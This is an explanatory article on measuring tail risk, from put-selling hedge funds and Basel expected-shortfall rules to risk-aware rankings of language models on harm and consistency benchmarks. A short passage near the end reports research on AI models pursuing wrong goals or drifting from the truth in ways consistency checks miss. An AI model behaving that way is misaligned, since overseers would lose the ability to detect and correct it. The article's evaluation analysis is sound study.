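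Later research did not support infinite variance. Dacorogna and colleagues (2001), quoted in the online collection *Stylized Facts*, concluded that the variance of returns is most probably finite, while the fourth moment tends to diverge. They also found that returns over short intervals have heavier tails than returns over long ones, which contradicts Mandelbrot's claim that the distribution keeps the same shape across intervals. If they are right, an investment's volatility can be estimated with enough data, although this does not establish how much an investor learns from it.

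### A fund that looks riskless

Suppose that each month, independently, a fund gains 1% with probability 0.995 or loses 60% with probability 0.005. Its average return is 0.995 × 1% − 0.005 × 60%, or about 0.7% a month. The two possible returns are 61 percentage points apart, so the standard deviation is 61 × √(0.995 × 0.005), or about 4.3%. The kurtosis is about 198.

An investor sees none of these figures, only a record of past returns. Five years of monthly returns can look like this:

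| Losses in 60 months | Probability | Average monthly return | Measured volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 1.00% | 0 |
| One | 22.3% | −0.02% | 7.8% |
| Two | 3.3% | −1.03% | 10.9% |
| Three or more | 0.3% | lower still | higher still |

In nearly three-quarters of five-year records, the fund's measured volatility is zero. In the rest, it is at least 1.8 times the true volatility of 4.3%. The Sharpe ratio divides by volatility, so in the first group it is infinite if the safe asset pays less than 1% a month. Over five years without a bad month, $100 grows to about $182. A single bad month then reduces it to $73, and the fund needs 93 good months in a row to get back to $182.

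The first error is in the sampling. The record doesn't contain the loss, so every figure calculated from it is wrong, including the mean and the variance. More data would eventually correct the error, but a record of monthly returns must cover about 50 years to have a 95% chance of including even one loss. Lo (2001) similarly calculates in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that if an event has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 years of data.

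The second error remains even if the investor learns the exact mean and volatility. The fund would look much like the American stock market on these two measures. *Option Strategies* (Santa-Clara and Saretto, 2004) reports that S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, returned an average of 0.8% a month between 1985 and 2001, with the same standard deviation as the invented fund, 4.3%. If the fund's returns were normal, it would lose money in about 44% of months, and its worst month in 200 would typically be a loss of about 10%. It actually loses money in 0.5% of months, and loses 60% each time.

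That loss lies 14 standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a loss at least as large is about 2 in 10⁴⁵. The variance is correct, but it is the wrong moment to use here because it combines the size and frequency of losses in one number, and the investor cannot separate the two even with more data on the variance.

*Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, a set of course notes, illustrates the sampling error with real share prices. Every month from 1994 to October 2025, an invented fund sells insurance against falls in the American stock market. It goes bankrupt in August 1998, October 2008 and March 2020, and starts again with new money each time.

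| | Without the three bankrupt months | All months |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 25.1% | −27.2% |
| Annual volatility | 16.8% | 210.8% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.50 | −0.13 |

Three months out of more than 380 turn an excellent investment into a disastrous one. The size of the effect is partly artificial, because the notes calculate the price of the insurance from a fixed volatility instead of market prices. If real buyers paid more for protection against crashes, the fund could have earned the same income by selling less of it, and would have lost less.

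### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo invented a fund with a similar strategy, called Capital Decimation Partners, and based it on actual market prices. The fund sells *put options* on the S&P 500. The buyer of a put pays a fee, the premium, for protection if the index falls below a fixed level, the strike price. If the index is below the strike price when the option expires, the seller pays the difference. Otherwise the seller keeps the premium and pays nothing.

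The fund starts with $10 million and follows a mechanical rule:

1. On each monthly expiry date, it sells puts with a strike price about 7% below the current index and at most three months to run.
2. It sells as many as its capital allows. The exchange requires sellers to deposit collateral, called *margin*, and the fund can use about 60% of its capital to meet this requirement.
3. A month later, it revalues its puts at current prices. If the required margin has grown beyond what the fund can cover, it buys puts back. If there is room, it sells more.

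On 20 December 1991, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360 and collected about $1.06 million. By 17 January the index had risen to 419. The puts had lost most of their value, which gave the fund a profit of $805,000, or 8.1% of its capital, in four weeks.

Between 18 September and 16 October 1992, the index fell by 2.6%. It stayed above the strike price of every put the fund had sold, but the puts became more expensive and the fund lost 2.8%. The required margin rose from $8.3 million to $10.2 million, while the amount the fund could cover fell to $8.1 million, so it had to cut its position from 2,370 contracts to 1,873. In a much larger fall, the fund would have to buy back puts at many times the price it had received for them.

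That did not happen in the eight years of the simulation:

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly standard deviation | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

Over the whole period, the fund was more volatile than the index, so its attraction was its high Sharpe ratio rather than low volatility. But an investor could easily have lowered the volatility and kept the high Sharpe ratio by holding some cash. With 62% of their money in the fund and the rest in cash, they would have matched the index's volatility and earned about 2.3% a month, before interest on the cash.

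From 1993 to 1997, before the fund's first serious loss, the monthly returns that Lo lists for it have a standard deviation of 2.2%, compared with 2.6% for the index. The fund's only loss in those 60 months was 0.1%, while the index fell in 21 of them. An investor who studied that record would have seen twice the index's average return with less volatility. In August and September 1998, the fund lost 31%, more than twice as much as the index. It then recovered with its two best months and ended the year up 87%.

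Lo overstated the fund's 1992 profit by about $755,000. A reader of Econbrowser, the blog where the economist James Hamilton described the fund, found the mistake by checking that year's trades, and Lo's list of trades confirms the error. The correction lowers the 1992 return from 46.9% to about 39%, still far above the index's 14%. Lo lists individual trades only for 1992, so readers can't check the other years in the same way.

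Hamilton adds that anyone who follows this strategy for long enough will meet a fall that wipes out all their capital. A fund's holdings don't always reveal this danger. Lo's second invented fund owns no options, but it trades ordinary shares with borrowed money in a pattern that reproduces a put seller's gains and losses. When the price of one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding more than fivefold. To an investor reading the weekly reports, the manager would seem to be buying shares when they are cheap.

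### Maximising the Sharpe ratio

Lo's fund achieves a high Sharpe ratio with a simple rule. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out how a manager with no forecasting skill could maximize the ratio.

They first show that unusually large gains can lower the Sharpe ratio. In their example, an analyst always knows which companies in an industry will do better than the others, buys those and bets against the rest. Using American share prices from 1981 to 1999, the analyst never has a losing year. The annual returns range from 46% to 101% and average 64%, but the Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 because the returns vary so much from year to year. If the analyst gave up everything earned above 46% each year, the returns would be identical and the ratio would be infinite.

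A real manager can sell the largest gains instead of throwing them away. *Call options* give their buyers the profit from a rise in the index above a set level, and the seller receives a premium in return. Selling puts brings in more premiums, in exchange for covering other people's losses in a crash. To find the best combination, Goetzmann and colleagues assume that the manager can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome of the index. The return that maximises the ratio is then

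return in an outcome = average return + γ × (1 − price of the outcome / probability of the outcome)

Here γ is a positive constant, returns are measured above the safe rate, and the "price" is what the market charges for $1 paid in that outcome, adjusted for interest. Investors pay extra for money that arrives in a crash, when they need it most, so the price exceeds the probability in bad outcomes and the formula gives the manager low returns there. In booms, the ratio of price to probability falls towards zero, so the return can never exceed the average plus γ. In crashes, the ratio has no upper limit under the standard model of share prices, so the losses have no limit either. The distribution of returns therefore has a fat left tail and a right tail that is cut off.

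In one example, the index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and the safe rate is 5%. The strategy that maximizes the annual Sharpe ratio raises it from 0.63 to 0.75. To an investor who trusts the ratio, this looks like about two extra percentage points of return a year. But skewness falls from 0.5 to −2.7, and kurtosis rises from 3.4 to 17.8. A fund can achieve almost all of the improvement by selling two kinds of option. For each unit of the index it holds, it sells 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below the index's starting level and 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above it. Once the index has fallen by 12%, every further dollar it loses costs the fund $3.58.

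This effect depends on the assumptions. When the manager sets the strategy month by month instead of once a year, the Sharpe ratio in the same example improves by only 1.4%, and the kurtosis rises from 3.0 to 3.6. If the logarithm of the index follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the best strategy cuts off both tails. A high Sharpe ratio therefore doesn't prove that a strategy hides a crash risk, but in the standard model, a manager whose pay depends on the ratio has an incentive to take on that risk.

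### When the loss arrives

Victor Niederhoffer, an American fund manager, had sold puts on the S&P 500 before the index fell 6.9% on Monday 27 October 1997, its third straight daily fall. By the close, his funds could no longer meet their margin requirements. In a letter to his investors, which Santa-Clara and Saretto reprint, he wrote that the funds had taken risks and been "successful for a long time", but that their entire equity now appeared to be gone.

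He added that the funds might have survived if their brokers had been able to wait one more day. The index rose by 5.1% on the Tuesday. So the size of the fall was only part of the problem. Margin rules can force a seller of options to close a position before the market recovers, making a temporary loss permanent.

Santa-Clara and Saretto studied option prices from 1985 to 2002 and found that selling options was very profitable on average. Selling puts about 45 days from expiry, with strike prices 10% below the index, earned an average of 59% a month on the value of the options sold, but in the worst month the seller lost 20 times that value. They calculate that investors should avoid such strategies only if crashes were two or three times as frequent as in their data, which include one crash, in 1987. But once margin calls are included, the Sharpe ratio of one of the best strategies, which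 sells puts and calls together, drops below zero.

A high Sharpe ratio also misled the Art Institute of Chicago, which lost nearly $43 million in Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest ratio in the industry. Goetzmann and colleagues, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, write that part of the fund's success appears to have come from selling puts on American share indices. Its manager reportedly promised profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the shares fell by more than 30%. This resembles the invented fund that usually gains 1% and occasionally loses 60%.

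### In defence of variance

Variance ranks risks correctly when the investments have distributions of the same shape and differ only in their average and scale. If two such funds have the same average return, the more volatile one has the larger loss at every level of probability below one half. This holds for normal distributions and for heavy-tailed ones such as Student's *t* with a fixed number of degrees of freedom above 2, so heavy tails alone do not make volatility misleading. Volatility misleads when an investor compares investments whose distributions have different shapes, such as a share index and a fund that sells insurance against falls in that index.

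Even then, the error is often small. In 1979 Markowitz and the economist Haim Levy tested several standard descriptions of investors' preferences on historical returns. They found that investors who knew only the mean and variance of each investment's returns could typically choose almost as well as those who knew the whole distribution.

Suppose an investor in the fund that gains 1% or loses 60% wants the fastest long-run growth. The exact measure of growth is the average of ln(1 + *r*), where *r* is the monthly return. For small returns, ln(1 + *r*) is close to *r* − *r*²/2, whose average depends only on the mean and variance of returns. This approximation is less accurate for a loss as large as 60%, so it puts the fund's growth at 0.60% a month, when the exact figure is 0.53%. An investor who relied on variance would be somewhat too optimistic, but not badly wrong.

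Borrowing can make the approximation inaccurate. If loans were interest-free, the approximation would have an investor put 3.7 times their own capital into the fund, while the exact calculation gives 1.16 times. At 3.7 times, one bad month would lose the investor more than twice their capital. The approximation works as long as no single outcome takes a large share of the investor's wealth, but borrowing and selling options can both violate that condition.

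Many professionals understood these limits. The 1969 book *An Introduction to Risk and Return* has an appendix on the assumptions behind measuring risk by the standard deviation of past returns. Lo writes that most sophisticated investors can avoid managers who build a record by selling puts. He does not object to the bet itself. Companies that reinsure against natural catastrophes take on the same kind of risk, with small regular premiums and rare, enormous losses. They know how large each type of loss can be and how likely it is, and they hold reserves to match.

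## Measuring the average of the worst outcomes

A reinsurer deciding how much to hold in reserve needs a dollar amount. Volatility can provide one only if the analyst knows the shape of the distribution, and kurtosis can't provide one because it has no units. Banks and their regulators settled on value at risk and expected shortfall, which describe the bad end of the distribution in dollars. Researchers have since used expected shortfall to compare language models, but so far it has added less information to the ordinary average than its promoters suggest.

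### Value at risk and expected shortfall

*Value at risk* is the loss that an investment exceeds only with a stated small probability. Let *L* be the loss, with gains counted as negative losses, and let *c* be a level such as 95%. Then

VaR at level *c* = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ *c*

A portfolio with a one-day value at risk of $1 million at the 95% level loses more than $1 million on at most one day in 20. The value at risk would be the same whether the portfolio lost $1.1 million or $50 million on those days.

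*Expected shortfall* is the average loss within the worst share of outcomes, 1 − *c*:

ES at level *c* = 1/(1 − *c*) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from *c* to 1

The integral adds up the value at risk at every level above *c*, and the division turns that total into an average. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes and a level of 95%, the result is the average of the 50 largest losses.

To show how the measures differ, the table compares two funds with the same mean return and the same volatility of 4.3%. One is the invented fund that gains 1% in most months and loses 60% with probability 0.005, and the other has normally distributed returns. All figures are losses as a percentage of the investment.

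| Level | VaR, crash fund | VaR, normal fund | ES, crash fund | ES, normal fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −1.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| 97.5% | −1.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 99% | −1.0 | 9.3 | 29.5 | 10.8 |

The crash fund's value at risk is a gain of 1% at all three levels, because its only loss is too rare to reach the cutoff. Expected shortfall includes that loss but averages it with ordinary months. At the 95% level, the worst 5% of months are the 0.5% that lose 60% and another 4.5% that gain 1%, so the average loss is (0.005 × 60 − 0.045 × 1)/0.05 = 5.1%. The normal fund's is 8.2%, so an investor who feared ruin and used this level would pick the wrong fund. At 97.5%, the order reverses. Choosing the level therefore requires some idea of how rare the feared loss is.

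Expected shortfall exists whenever the mean loss is finite, which for a power-law tail requires an exponent α above 1, while kurtosis is finite only if α is above 4. For losses that follow an exact power law, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk, which is 1.5 times for an exponent of 3 and three times for an exponent of 1.5. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the ratio at the 99% level is only 1.15, so a much larger ratio is a sign of a heavy tail.

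### Two loans and the idea of coherence

Value at risk has a second defect, which appears when someone combines investments. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Together they have these outcomes:

| Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16% |
| 100 | 7.68% |
| 200 | 0.16% |

Each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk at the 95% level is 0. The pair has only a 92.16% chance of losing nothing, so its value at risk is 100. By this measure, combining two riskless loans creates risk, and a bank could reduce its reported risk to zero by booking them in separate subsidiaries.

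Expected shortfall gives a more sensible result. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average is 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 160, the sum of the two separate figures, so pooling the loans reduces the measured risk. The pair's expected shortfall can never exceed that sum, because neither loan can lose more on average over the pair's worst 5% of outcomes than over its own worst 5%.

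Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, made this one of four properties that a measure of risk should have. They call a measure *coherent* if it has all four:

- If one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high (monotonicity).
- The risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).
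- Doubling a position doubles its risk (positive homogeneity).
- Adding $1,000 in cash to a position lowers its risk by $1,000 (translation invariance).

Expected shortfall is coherent, but value at risk is not, because it lacks subadditivity. The standard deviation fails the first condition because adding cash leaves it unchanged. It fails the last because a free lottery ticket has a higher standard deviation than no ticket, although the ticket can't lose money. Kurtosis fails even the third condition, which the standard deviation meets, because it stays the same when the stakes double.

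The loan example is somewhat contrived, because the 4% probability of loss lies just below the 5% cutoff. At the 99% level, each loan has a value at risk of 100 and so does the pair, so pooling halves the total. Value at risk is also subadditive for jointly normal returns at any level above 50%. Subadditivity is also a debatable requirement for whole companies. If two banks are separate, one can fail while the other survives, but after a merger the losses of one part can use up the capital of the other.

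### From 99% value at risk to 97.5% expected shortfall

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree on minimum capital for banks, based its capital rules for trading losses on value at risk. Banks calculated it over ten days at the 99% level, according to AnalystPrep's study notes, *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*. In the 2008 financial crisis, some banks lost far more on trading than the required capital could absorb.

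The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) found that value at risk failed to capture tail risk and that the ten-day calculation had encouraged banks to take on such risk. For example, a bank can sell insurance against an event with a 0.9% probability and collect the premium without raising its 99% value at risk, however large the payout would be. The invented crash fund would have needed no capital under the old measure, but under the 97.5% expected shortfall that the Committee chose, it would need capital equal to 11.2% of the investment.

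For a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall is nearly the same as the 99% value at risk, despite the lower level. The first lies 2.34 standard deviations from the mean and the second 2.33. A trading desk with normally distributed results would therefore need about the same capital as before, and one with a heavier tail would need more. For Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the increase is only 11%, even though the kurtosis is infinite.

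The Basel Committee (2016) adopted expected shortfall in its revised standard to ensure "prudent capture" of tail risk, and the January 2019 version, *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, kept it. A better formula can't supply losses that are missing from the data, so the Committee also required banks to calibrate their models to a period of severe market stress instead of the recent past. It also replaced the assumption that banks can sell everything within ten days with periods of up to a year for assets that are hard to sell. According to the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), the revised standard raises capital requirements for market risk by an average of 22% over the interim rules brought in after the crisis. This figure doesn't separate the effect of expected shortfall from that of the other changes.

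### Ranking language models by their worst answers

An evaluator can apply expected shortfall to a language model by treating each answer as an outcome and its score as the gain or loss. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses scores for which higher is better, so the worst outcomes are in the low tail. It compares models at every level instead of a single one such as 95%. One model *dominates* another if its average score over the worst share *p* of its answers is at least as high as the other's for every *p* up to 100%. Every risk-averse user, meaning anyone who fears a drop in quality more than they value an equal rise, would then prefer the dominant model or be indifferent.

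Models rarely dominate each other so cleanly, so the method measures how close they come:

1. It converts each automatic measure of quality into a percentile among all the models' answers, then combines the percentiles for each answer into one score between 0 and 1.
2. For each model, it computes *F*(*p*), which is *p* times the average score of the worst share *p* of answers.
3. For each pair of models A and B, it computes a violation ratio, ∫ max(*F*_B − *F*_A, 0)² d*p* / ∫ (*F*_B − *F*_A)² d*p*. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A.
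4. It averages each model's ratios against all the others and ranks the models, with the lowest average first.

Nitsure and colleagues tried this on 5,000 instructions answered by 12 models, with eight measures of how well each reply matched the expected one. They compared the result with the *mean win rate* common on public leaderboards, which counts how often a model beats the others but not by how much. These are six of the twelve models:

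| Model | Rank by mean win rate | Rank by all quantiles | Rank by tail averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Flan-T5 falls from sixth place to last, which the paper presents as a warning that win rates conceal failures. A tail ranking based on ChatGPT's scores for the same answers also places it low, at eleventh. But the middle column, which compares whole distributions without giving extra weight to bad answers, already puts Flan-T5 eleventh, and none of the twelve models moves by more than two places between that column and the last one. Most of the change therefore comes from taking the size of the differences into account, which counting wins does not do but an ordinary average score would.

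A second test measured toxic language. Five models completed about 20,000 prompts ten times each, and an automatic classifier scored the completions for insults, threats and four other kinds of toxicity. On the full set, the tail ranking again matched the ranking by all quantiles. When the classifier read only the completions, MPT-30B was the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most.

The tail measures did rank some models differently from one common rule, the mean minus the standard deviation. For attacks on people's identity in replies to harmless prompts, the rule put Llama 2 7B first and MPT-30B second, and the tail measures reversed them. For threats, two other pairs of adjacent models switched places. Like the Sharpe ratio, the rule penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. If model A always scores 0, and model B scores 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, B is never worse,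 but the rule gives A 0 and B 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The method has two weaknesses in measuring rare, severe failures. First, percentiles don't show how severe a failure is, because the worst answer in the pool scores close to 0 whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next one. Second, a complete failure on one answer in 1,000 can change *F*(*p*) by at most 0.001 at any *p*, and can change the average score by no more than that. The method is therefore more useful to someone who wants fewer poor answers in general than to someone who fears a catastrophe.

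Another limitation is that combining the percentiles without keeping the links between the measures can miss answers that are bad in several ways at once. A method that keeps those links brought the ranking closer to ChatGPT's, but took an hour and a half for 5,000 answers instead of less than a second. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a faster test that compares models on all the measures jointly, in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*.

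### The worst 5% of prompts in SHARP

Abhishek and colleagues use expected shortfall in its usual form. Their SHARP framework hardly changed the ranking of eleven models. Each model answers each of the 901 prompts once, and its worst 5% is 46 prompts, which can differ between models. The result depends heavily on the framework's definition of harm.

The three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, score every answer from 0 to 1 on each of the four kinds of harm, from bias to unreliable information. A formula that lies between the average and the maximum combines the three judges' scores, so that one alarmed judge counts for more than in a simple average. If the four resulting scores are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the total harm of the answer is

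*L* = −ln(1 − *h*₁) − ln(1 − *h*₂) − ln(1 − *h*₃) − ln(1 − *h*₄)

A score of 0.5 on one kind of harm adds 0.69 to the total, a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 and a score of 0.99 adds 4.6. The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so part of the tail comes from the formula. If every judge gives an answer the maximum bias score, bias alone adds 13.8. That number comes from a constant of one millionth, added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and doesn't measure an amount of harm. A constant of one billionth would have made it 20.7.

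The table shows six of the models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of a model's total harm score that comes from its worst 46 prompts.

| Model | Average harm | Average over the worst 5% (95% interval) | Share from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 43% |
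| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 20% |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks between the two measures, and their intervals overlap. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the interval for the difference between their tails includes zero, yet the paper uses them as its example of a "decision flip", in which similar averages hide different tails. In the results, every pair of models whose tails differ more than twofold has averages at least 2.8 times apart, although the abstract reports tail differences that large between models with similar averages.

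Of the four types of harm, unreliable information has the highest average score in all eleven models. Over the worst 5% of prompts for each type, however, bias has the highest average in nine of them. A developer who looked only at overall averages would start with accuracy, and might miss that the most extreme answers are often the biased ones. Some of this may again come from the scoring, because the formula for bias multiplies the score by up to 1.5 if the bias is explicit or affects several groups at once, and the other three formulas have no such multiplier.

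The last column of the table also shows why it is worth continuing to measure the tail. In the safest model, 5% of the prompts account for more than half the measured harm, compared with a fifth in the least safe. As models improve on ordinary prompts, the rare bad answers make up more of the remaining harm. Their average is also harder to estimate precisely, since it is calculated from 46 answers instead of 901. For Llama 3.1 405B, the interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate, compared with 7% for the overall average.

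### Failures rarer than the cutoff

Most safety tests record only whether a model passed or failed each item, and there expected shortfall adds nothing. Suppose a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, and the failure rate *p* is below 5%. The worst 5% of items then contains every failure, and the rest are passes, so

ES at the 95% level = *p*/0.05

This is just 20 times the failure rate. Two models that fail on 1% and 2% of items have expected shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.4, so they rank the same as they do by failure rate. The measure is even less useful for failure rates above 5%, because it equals 1 whether a model fails on 6% of items or 60%. Abhishek and colleagues define the measure slightly differently, as the average of all results at or above the value at risk. When the failure rate is below 5%, the value at risk is 0 and every item qualifies, so their formula gives the failure rate, *p*.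 For their finely graded scores, the two definitions agree almost exactly.

Grading severity doesn't solve the problem by itself. If at least 95% of answers score 0, expected shortfall at the 95% level is 20 times the average severity, whatever scores the failures have. A reader would learn more from the failure rate and the average severity of the failures, reported together.

The choice of level can also reverse a comparison, as it did with the two funds. In the earlier hypothetical example, one model makes a single major fabrication, graded 4, in 1,000 answers, and a sloppy model makes 64 trivial slips, each graded 0.5.

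| Worst share of 1,000 answers | Number of answers | ES, one fabrication | ES, 64 slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The model with the fabrication looks worse only if the average covers fewer than eight answers. With so few answers, the result depends on one or two items, and another test of the same size might not contain the fabrication. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000, and one that occurs once in 10,000 has a 90% chance. If the failure is absent, neither the average nor expected shortfall at any level reflects it.

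Larger tests help, but the number of answers needed grows quickly as failures get rarer. An evaluator needs 50,000 answers to average 50 from the worst 0.1%, and 50 million to average 50 from the worst one in a million. Estimating such rare failures from a smaller test means extrapolating beyond its worst answer. This requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, and Zhou found that estimates of that shape are fragile.

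## What averages and error bars in AI safety reports say

Evaluators rarely publish averages over a model's worst answers. They usually give a benchmark score, sometimes with a ± figure. That figure can stand for different quantities, but none of them measures how much harm the failures do. A reader who knows finance may take it for something like volatility.

### Four kinds of spread

| Kind of spread | What varies | What it can show |
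|---|---|---|
| Across items | Results on different questions or tasks | Whether failures cluster on certain items |
| Across runs | Results when the same model tries the same item again | How repeatable the model's behaviour is |
| Standard error | The average score, over fresh samples of items | How precisely the test measures the failure rate |
| Between benchmarks | One model's scores on different tests | Which kinds of task the model handles badly |

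On a pass/fail test, the spread across items and the spread across runs add up to a fixed total. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a model fails item *i* on a single try, and let *p* be the average of these chances, which is the failure rate. For one try at a randomly chosen item,

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across items + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The variance of *p*ᵢ is the spread across items, and the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is the spread across runs. Suppose one model always fails the same 10% of items, and another has a 10% chance of failing any item. Both have a failure rate of 10% and a total variance of 0.09. This variance is entirely across items for the first model and entirely across runs for the second. Telling the two models apart requires running the same items more than once.

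Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran such repeats on 544 problems that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each of 18 models tried every version six times. From those tries, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would succeed at least once in four tries, and how often it would succeed every time. These are five of the models:

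| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times in four | Right four times on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

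Astra is the most consistent of the 18 models. It fails 2.2% of single tries and fails all four of four tries 2.1% of the time, so asking again hardly ever helps. Sol fails 2.7% of single tries, but fails all four only 1.6% of the time. The gap between the two models is within the margin of error, but Astra's own figures leave little doubt that its low run-to-run spread comes partly from problems it consistently gets wrong.

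The last column looks alarming because it requires 16 successes in a row. If Astra's tries were independent, each with a 97.8% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the failures cluster on a few problems. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall comes from problems that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from problems it sometimes solved.

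These figures apply a strict standard of consistency, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which accounts for 4.4 points of its shortfall in the last column. All of these lapses may still matter to someone using the model to control machinery.

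### Consistent errors and scattered errors

When an answer is a number, statisticians can split the error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

average squared error = bias² + variance

A model's bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and its variance measures the spread of its answers across runs. If the correct answer is 10, a model that always gives 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that gives 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4.

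Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied this split to advanced AI models in a paper they presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes and criticises their paper. The researchers found that errors become more scattered as tasks get harder, and they call this scattered kind of failure a "hot mess". They concluded that future AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

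Kinne accepts the measurements but not the conclusion. The method needs a known correct answer for every question, and many decisions in medicine or finance have no agreed answer. Kinne also describes how a model's answers could agree with one another while gradually moving away from the truth, which consistency checks would miss. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, and so has a stake in this. The objection is weaker for questions with known answers, because drift away from them appears as bias. But it is a good objection to checking only whether a model's answers agree with each other.

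Bias and variance show which model is more dangerous only if the data include the size of the errors. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. One assistant always answers 102 milligrams, so its error is all bias. Another answers 100 milligrams 99.9% of the time and 1,000 milligrams the other 0.1%, so its error is almost all variance. Only the 1,000-milligram answer might kill a patient, but four runs have a 99.6% chance of missing it, and the second assistant would then look accurate and perfectly consistent.

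Safer models can also be less consistent. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools. Larger models are generally safer, but smaller ones are often at least as consistent. The evaluation suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

### The standard error and the spread between tests

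The ± after a benchmark score most usefully gives the standard error or a multiple of it. For a pass/fail test with *n* independent items,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. The formula for the standard error includes the failure rate and the number of items, but not how much harm each failure does. When failure rates are below 50%, a model that fails less often gets both a better score and a smaller standard error.

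Authors do not always say what the number after a ± sign measures. Suppose a model's toxicity scores average 0.10 over 10,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.20. An evaluator could correctly report 0.10 ± 0.20 (standard deviation), 0.10 ± 0.002 (standard error) or 0.10 ± 0.004 (95% margin of error). Yu and colleagues point out that a mean with a standard deviation reflects only the instability of the measurements. It can't show whether the automatic scorer's toxicity scores correspond to any harm to people.

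Repeating the same items also adds less information than collecting the same number of independent answers. Astra's score of 97.8% comes from 3,264 answers. If these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues report 1.5 points because they treat each family of four related problems as one unit when estimating the margin.

An average over several safety benchmarks mixes different kinds of behaviour, so it can't show which kind a model does poorly on. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with a statistical method that infers underlying traits from answers to individual test items. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends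 on context.

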